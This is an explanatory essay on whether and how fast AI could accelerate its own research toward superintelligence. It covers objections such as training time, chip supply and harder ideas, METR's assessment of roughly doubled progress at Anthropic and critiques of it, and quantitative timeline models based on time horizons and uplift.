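Forethought argues that these delays lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so each step can still be shorter than the last. If every step took 50% longer, ten doublings that would otherwise take 20 months would take 30. The weak point is the assumption that the proportional delay stays constant. It might grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about, and then the loop could slow down.

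### Steps that can't be hurried

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time an AI takes to produce a better AI the "generation time" of the feedback loop. The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, which is why software quality can become infinite on a particular date. If each improvement takes at least some minimum time, this never happens, no matter how big the improvements are.

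Growth in steps can still be extremely fast. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of its current ability, which takes an AI from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. At three months per generation, this takes one year. If each generation only doubled the AI's ability, it would reach 16 in the same time. Over several years, the gain per generation therefore matters more than a fixed training time. Training time matters a great deal for a gap of six months, because only two generations fit.

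Companies can shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training run or by finding ways to train it faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either can help.

Other work has to happen in order too. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In the usual growth models, which have no such limit, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion.

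Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds that the ability to divide up research and recombine the results must also improve. If it improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks automation will probably still lead to a technological explosion.

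Copies of an AI may be easier to coordinate than people, but they have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

### Building more hardware

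If better software isn't enough to get from AGI to superintelligence, AI companies will need more chips. They can use better software almost immediately, but new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. AI might speed up the design of a chip factory, but the concrete would still take as long to set.

But the supply of AI chips is already growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, computing power would grow a thousandfold in just under six years, even if software stopped improving. If AGI needed a thousand times more computing power to become superintelligence, the gap would be about six years.

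That growth may not last. It relies heavily on investors' money, and shortages of power or capital could slow it. If computing power grew by 30% a year instead, a thousandfold increase would take 26 years. A gap of decades therefore becomes much more likely if the software loop fades and data centre construction slows at the same time.

### Harder ideas and Thorstad's objections

Research also tends to get harder as it goes on. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In medicine, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so companies needed far more people and money to maintain that pace.

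He has four other objections to explosive growth. The claim that it will happen is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. A single bottleneck could stop it. Physical limits could too, since transistors are already close to the size of atoms. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become that much more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in players' ratings.

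Thorstad thinks the opposing philosophical arguments are too weak to answer these objections. He says Chalmers's example of Turing confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several ways to improve an AI quickly, such as training it on a whole library. Thorstad accepts that many of these might work but sees no reason to think they would sustain rapid growth for long.

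The objection about chess is the easiest to answer, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. The right scale for intelligence is harder to determine.

The feedback equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through b. Chip companies had to hire more people to keep up, while better AI would automatically increase the supply of AI researchers. Whether that increase is enough depends on r. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With the average values behind those estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. But in two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1, and the estimates leave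 out the need for chips. Cutting them to a third to account for chips would leave r at about 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI doesn't yet speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They calculate that this would require a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, though it has been rising.

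Thorstad is also arguing against AI that is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and superintelligence need not be that extreme. He allows that harder ideas may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If the step from AGI to superintelligence is that small, growth wouldn't have to keep accelerating. His warning against extending a curve too far is more convincing. A famous 1960 paper extended the curve of world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

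### The Erdil–Kokotajlo debate

In November 2026 Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about whether the software loop, with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, could continue through many factors of ten before stalling. If it did, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to consider this likely. He gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and said that Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%.

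Patel's summary gives slightly different numbers. It puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Three years from the discussion would be late 2029, so Erdil's own figure for before 2029 may be a little lower.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which fits a gradual process in which AI takes over one kind of work after another. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. His median also includes the chance of an early explosion. If he gives that a 20% chance and thinks it would bring full automation well before 2040, the other 80% of cases must supply the remaining 30 percentage points of his 50% chance by 2040. Full automation by 2040 would then have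 only about a 38% chance without an early explosion, so his median for those cases would be later than 2040.

Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has fully automated AI research, because he thinks the automated researchers would solve them. Erdil thinks data and chips are among the things that limit those researchers.

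## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies already use AI for much of their research, so outsiders can start to measure how much this speeds up AI progress instead of only modelling it. The most detailed evidence is about Anthropic, which gave METR access to its staff and data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion covers only tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results.

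### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its assessment of Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Some of the benchmark scores were for unreleased models, which METR didn't ask to try itself.

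Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Bot Mutiny also notes that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

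Anthropic had been more cautious in a public document in August, which described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the figure just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. The company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

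### How the capability index works

The public evidence for a doubling comes mainly from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, and models from different years have often taken different tests. The index therefore estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, from the whole pattern of results. A model that does well on benchmarks where most others fail gets a high score, even if it was never tested on the older, easier ones.

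METR used Anthropic's version, called AECI, and included unreleased models, dated by the day most employees got access to them. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread with redrawn versions of METR's graph, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15.

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the scale itself. Going from 130 points to 140 may be a bigger or smaller step than going from 140 to 150, depending on how difficulty is spread across tasks. When METR tried other assumptions about this, the speed-up ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

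The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Given all this and the evidence it couldn't publish, METR said it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with its large Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) The unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely. But dprkay finds that a leap at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. That would still be a large acceleration,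 but smaller than METR's.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of twice, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), the same factor that Lifland and colleagues estimated. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

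### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more, because progress also depends on other things. Cotra uses three steps to estimate how much more.

She starts from effective compute. Because it is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the growth rates of the two add:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency

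Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

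Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and experiment compute, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times the labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its former pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the labour speed-up is about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. She stresses that this differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way.

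Squaring magnifies any error in the measured acceleration. The table applies Cotra's method to several of METR's estimates. The calculations assume that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration, and they leave out the allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
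|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 4.8 | 23 |

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to estimate how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the average in October was about 12 times. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it doesn't confirm much, because METR's data could have produced almost any labour speed-up from 1.4 to 23 times. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

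### Other explanations for the acceleration

The pace of AI progress can double without much help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same training method a year later.

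Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives this explanation some support. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, and these could include a change in training methods. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then. OpenAI's pace remained roughly constant after its own change, so a sustained faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI has become the cause. METR has reasons for thinking AI has become the cause at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them.

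Another possible cause is faster growth in the compute used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule this out, and he thinks it is extremely likely. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would buy more.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

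software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute stays on trend, but only three times the labour if compute is at twice its trend level. If compute rises in proportion to labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half once the extra compute is counted, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

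It is reasonable to give AI credit for the past year's acceleration if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster. But AI can't produce more chips just by writing better software. If the acceleration needed twice the usual supply of experiment compute, continuing it will need still more, and the software feedback loop is weaker than Cotra's calculation suggests.

Tadepalli's other evidence comes from Google DeepMind. By late November, Google's new Gemini models had caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on public benchmarks. Six months earlier, its best public models had been well behind, and many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it as a leading company. Google caught up even though its own results on automating research looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If strong internal models speed up research as much as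 Cotra thinks, a company with weaker ones shouldn't have been able to catch up.

This is suggestive, but people outside the companies see only released models. Tadepalli accepts that Google is probably still behind internally. A company can also close a gap by spending more on compute or adopting ideas that its rivals found first. Google's return shows that a lead in research automation doesn't settle the race within six months, which is compatible with a fairly large speed-up at Anthropic.

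### Would a company rather lose 98% of its researchers?

A sevenfold speed-up in labour has implications that are hard to believe. Tadepalli took that figure as plausible when he first analysed METR's assessment, and Greenblatt's model converts it to an overall speed-up of about 1.6. Tadepalli later calculated that, if the sevenfold figure were right, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, before giving up its frontier AI models. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

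Both percentages follow from simple assumptions. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that output rises only with the square root of their number, making everyone seven times as fast would raise output as much as having 49 times as many people. A company could then keep one researcher in 49 and produce as much as before. The compute percentage follows from Greenblatt's exponents, under which a sevenfold gain in labour has about the same effect as an elevenfold gain in chips.

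OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question for *Research acceleration* (2026), its November report on how coding agents affect its work. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, either answer implies that labour speeds up by a factor of about 1.3. Greenblatt's model then gives an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, but not much higher.

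The survey question compared a better model with an older one, while Anthropic's threshold and Cotra's calculation compare working with AI to working with little or no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made OpenAI's researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided, their total speed-up would be about two. For the total to reach seven, GPT-5.2 alone would have to make them more than five times as fast. Anthropic may also get more help from its models than OpenAI does.

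Tadepalli suggests that the way Anthropic asked its staff may have inflated their answers. People who say that AI makes them 12 times as productive might hesitate to say 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same. He wrote his own review of METR's assessment in eight hours with AI and thinks it would have taken a working week without it. That is a fivefold speed-up, but only for one burst of suitable work.

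There is other evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers, whose tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools were speeding them up. In February 2026 METR wrote that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its newer trial gave only very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026). This was partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and partly because it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

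### Evidence from code and a controlled task

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding had a weight of one third in a Cobb-Douglas formula for research output, eight times the code would double that output.

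Thomas Kwa assumes in his calculation that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. But AI-written code may be wordier, and a company that can get code almost free will probably produce more of it for less important purposes. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If he is right, the speed-up is larger than the factor of 1.3 implied by OpenAI's survey, but it could be far below ten.

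A more direct way to measure uplift is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

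The pilot doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it measures only the improvement from one model to another, on a task with an easily measured result, and AI is especially good at such tasks. It also counts only hours of active human work, so a project that spends days waiting for experiments would speed up by less. Even so, changing the model once produced a gain of 1.8, compared with 1.3 from OpenAI's survey. This suggests that the gain on well-chosen tasks is larger than the gain researchers would trade for the model across all their work.

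### How well can AI do research on its own?

Most of the speed-up at Anthropic still comes from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that this might come soon. OpenAI described a similar situation in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). It said it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

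Two tests from October 2026 tried to measure AI's research ability, and their results seem to conflict. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Epoch reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

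In *TasteVal*, on the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best attempt by a human expert. The model and the experts each designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill made no difference.

Both results can be true because the tests measure different parts of research taste. *TasteVal* supplied much of the direction, and the model had to learn as much as it could from each experiment. Epoch's test required an original method, so a model could run sensible experiments and still fail if it didn't come up with the right idea. The tests also used different models, and Opus 5.5 might have done better on Epoch's task than Fable 5 did.

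The two tests also compared the models with different kinds of human work. The experts in *TasteVal* worked on tasks that someone else had chosen, while Epoch's test used a method already known to have succeeded. Many other researchers had presumably tried ideas that failed, and an ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have achieved little of the method's gain. Epoch's result therefore shows that these models couldn't reliably reproduce a human success, which is harder than matching a typical researcher.

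Both test results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. One researcher there told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. A company can progress much faster this way even if its AI rarely invents a new training method, because people can supply the ideas and decide which results to trust. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must by definition be able to replace those people, so it would have to succeed at both tasks like Epoch's and those in *TasteVal*.

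### What the acceleration means for the feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assesses two conclusions people have drawn from METR's findings. He is fairly sure that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, because AI is already better at research and improving faster. He is less sure that progress will keep accelerating from there to superintelligence.

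For that to happen, better AI must add a lot of research labour, that labour must raise research output without a shortage of chips holding it back, and the output must then produce much better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings most strengthen the case for the first link, from better AI to more labour. They also strengthen the case a little for the last link, from research to better AI, because some recent progress came from advances such as reasoning models, which improved AI more than researchers expected for their effort.

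Davidson argues that if extra labour alone has doubled the pace of AI progress, the strongest claims about a chip bottleneck must be wrong. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, with equal weights for each, algorithms could never improve more than twice as fast as before, however much labour was added. Cotra calculates that they are already improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. But Davidson's argument assumes that only labour has accelerated, and Tadepalli's main objection is that experiment compute probably accelerated too. If it did, a strong bottleneck could still exist, and Anthropic may have avoided it so far by using more chips.

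Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing its experiment compute for the past two years, though it may consider the figures commercially sensitive. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson still thinks a shortage of chips could slow progress later. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating indefinitely, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast, so advances that would otherwise take ten years would take three to five.

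## How do quantitative models produce a date?

METR's assessment of Anthropic measures how fast AI is improving now. To turn that into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how much better AI must get and how the pace will change on the way. Quantitative models make these estimates explicit, so readers can distinguish inputs based on data from guesses, some of which move the date by years.

### Computing power and the human brain

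The oldest method is to estimate the human brain's computing power and predict that AGI will arrive when machines match it. According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted the late 2020s.

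Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system like the brain, not just to run one. It counted improvements in algorithms as additional computing power ("effective compute"). Its median date for AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much computing power it takes to match a brain, but this uncertainty shifts the predicted date less when growth is fast. When computing power doubled every two years, a tenfold error in the requirement moved the date by almost seven years. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, a plausible recent rate, the same error moves it by eleven months.

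Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, a later one from Epoch AI, keep the brain-based requirement but let AI speed up research before it meets that requirement. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. Automating tasks speeds up research, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks. Davidson's model also covers spending on chips and research into better hardware, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* leaves out to treat software more carefully.

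With Davidson's original settings, the 2023 model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project thinks trends in benchmark scores are now a better guide than the brain to how much effective compute AGI needs. Its model simulates a leading AI company. People and AI write the code for experiments, which also need chips. Together, coding labour and chips determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it gets out of each one:

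research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ research effort / Sᵝ

Here S is software efficiency, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The second line adds detail to the feedback equation about where the research comes from. More efficient software raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research, and this raises software efficiency further.

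The forecasters give each input a range, draw values at random and run the simulation many times, so they get a spread of dates instead of one. Each run has three stages. AI first automates coding until it reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. It then automates research taste until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, and finally it improves itself towards superintelligence. The formulas stay the same throughout.

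In the first stage, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI eventually does every task. The forecasters have data on chips, staff and AI's current abilities, but they must guess how chips and staff will grow. They can't measure how much effective compute an AC would need, but by August 2026 they had three ways to estimate it, using task time horizons, uplift and revenue.

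### Task time horizons

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long the tasks it can handle take a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

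A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and it doesn't mean that the AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

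In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 and 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. Using this trend to predict when an AC will arrive also requires guessing what horizon an AC needs and whether later doublings will take as long as earlier ones. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

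The table shows how much these guesses matter. It starts from the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Anthropic's Mythos, released in April 2026, and counts a year as 2,000 working hours. The first doubling always takes four months. Unlike the full model, the calculation ignores changes in the supply of chips and labour.

| 80% horizon an AC needs | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last |
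|---|---|---|---|
| One month | October 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| One year | May 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 100 years | December 2028 | August 2031 | March 2038 |

Kokotajlo has considered that whole range, from one month to a hundred years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the requirement hardly matters, because even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months. The AI Futures Project prefers this pattern on theoretical grounds. It expects AI eventually to beat people at coding tasks of any length, which would be an infinite horizon that steady doubling never reaches. But METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. With Kokotajlo's other December settings unchanged, switching to steady doubling moved the AC's arrival from 2029 to 2034.

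The recent pace may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, put the doubling time at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and considered a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo suspected in December that the speed-up since 2024 came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Companies can't keep expanding it so fast once it uses most of their training compute.

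### Problems with the time horizon measure

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used in spring 2026, because too few of the tasks were hard enough for the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are only 15 months apart. An error in the trend matters more for dating an AC than an error in the latest measurement.

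The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts. The horizons changed a lot, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons would have grown faster than the graph shows.

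The statistician William Fithian found a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth in time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so the finding doesn't undermine the more recent trend, but the relationship could break down again for much longer tasks.

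Performance on real work may be a bigger problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam also finds that the difference is growing, which would make the lag longer. The AI Futures Project's requirement of a year-long horizon may already allow for some of this lag, since few coding tasks take anyone a year.

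METR has since added tasks that need judgment and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. In METR's November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. For one of the new tasks, AI models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good evaluation takes research taste, so this suggests that progress on coding tasks is a poor guide to the second stage of the model.

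### Uplift and revenue

Kokotajlo wrote in December that the speed-up AI gives programmers, called uplift, would be a much better trend to extrapolate if there were data on it. By August, he and his colleagues had decided there was enough data to try. They gave uplift more weight than time horizons because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an automated coder (AC) would provide.

An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so uplift minus one measures how much it helps. The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's method assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x for an AC. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

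months until AC = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.5x | 5.25 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift is only 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |
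| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| AC needs 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The starting uplifts in the table draw on three sources. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lower end of the results from METR's later trial with programmers, as a rough minimum. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4x. Greenblatt privately gave him an estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher.

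The doubling time depends even more on Anthropic's surveys of its staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which would mean doubling about every two months. But the later survey was about Mythos, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened that to five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgment.

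Even if people overestimate their own uplift by the same factor every time, they still distort the calculation, because the method subtracts one from each figure. If the true figures were 20% lower, the first survey would show no uplift and the growth rate would be infinite. The two surveys also aren't quite comparable, since the first figure was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean. The evidence for rapid growth is reasonable, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish well between a doubling time of three months and one of seven.

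The full model's median requirement is 32x. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lowered it to 20x because companies can use AI to finish a coding task even when it does the work less efficiently than a person. This guess affects the date less than the others do, since raising the requirement by 60% delays the AC by only about four months.

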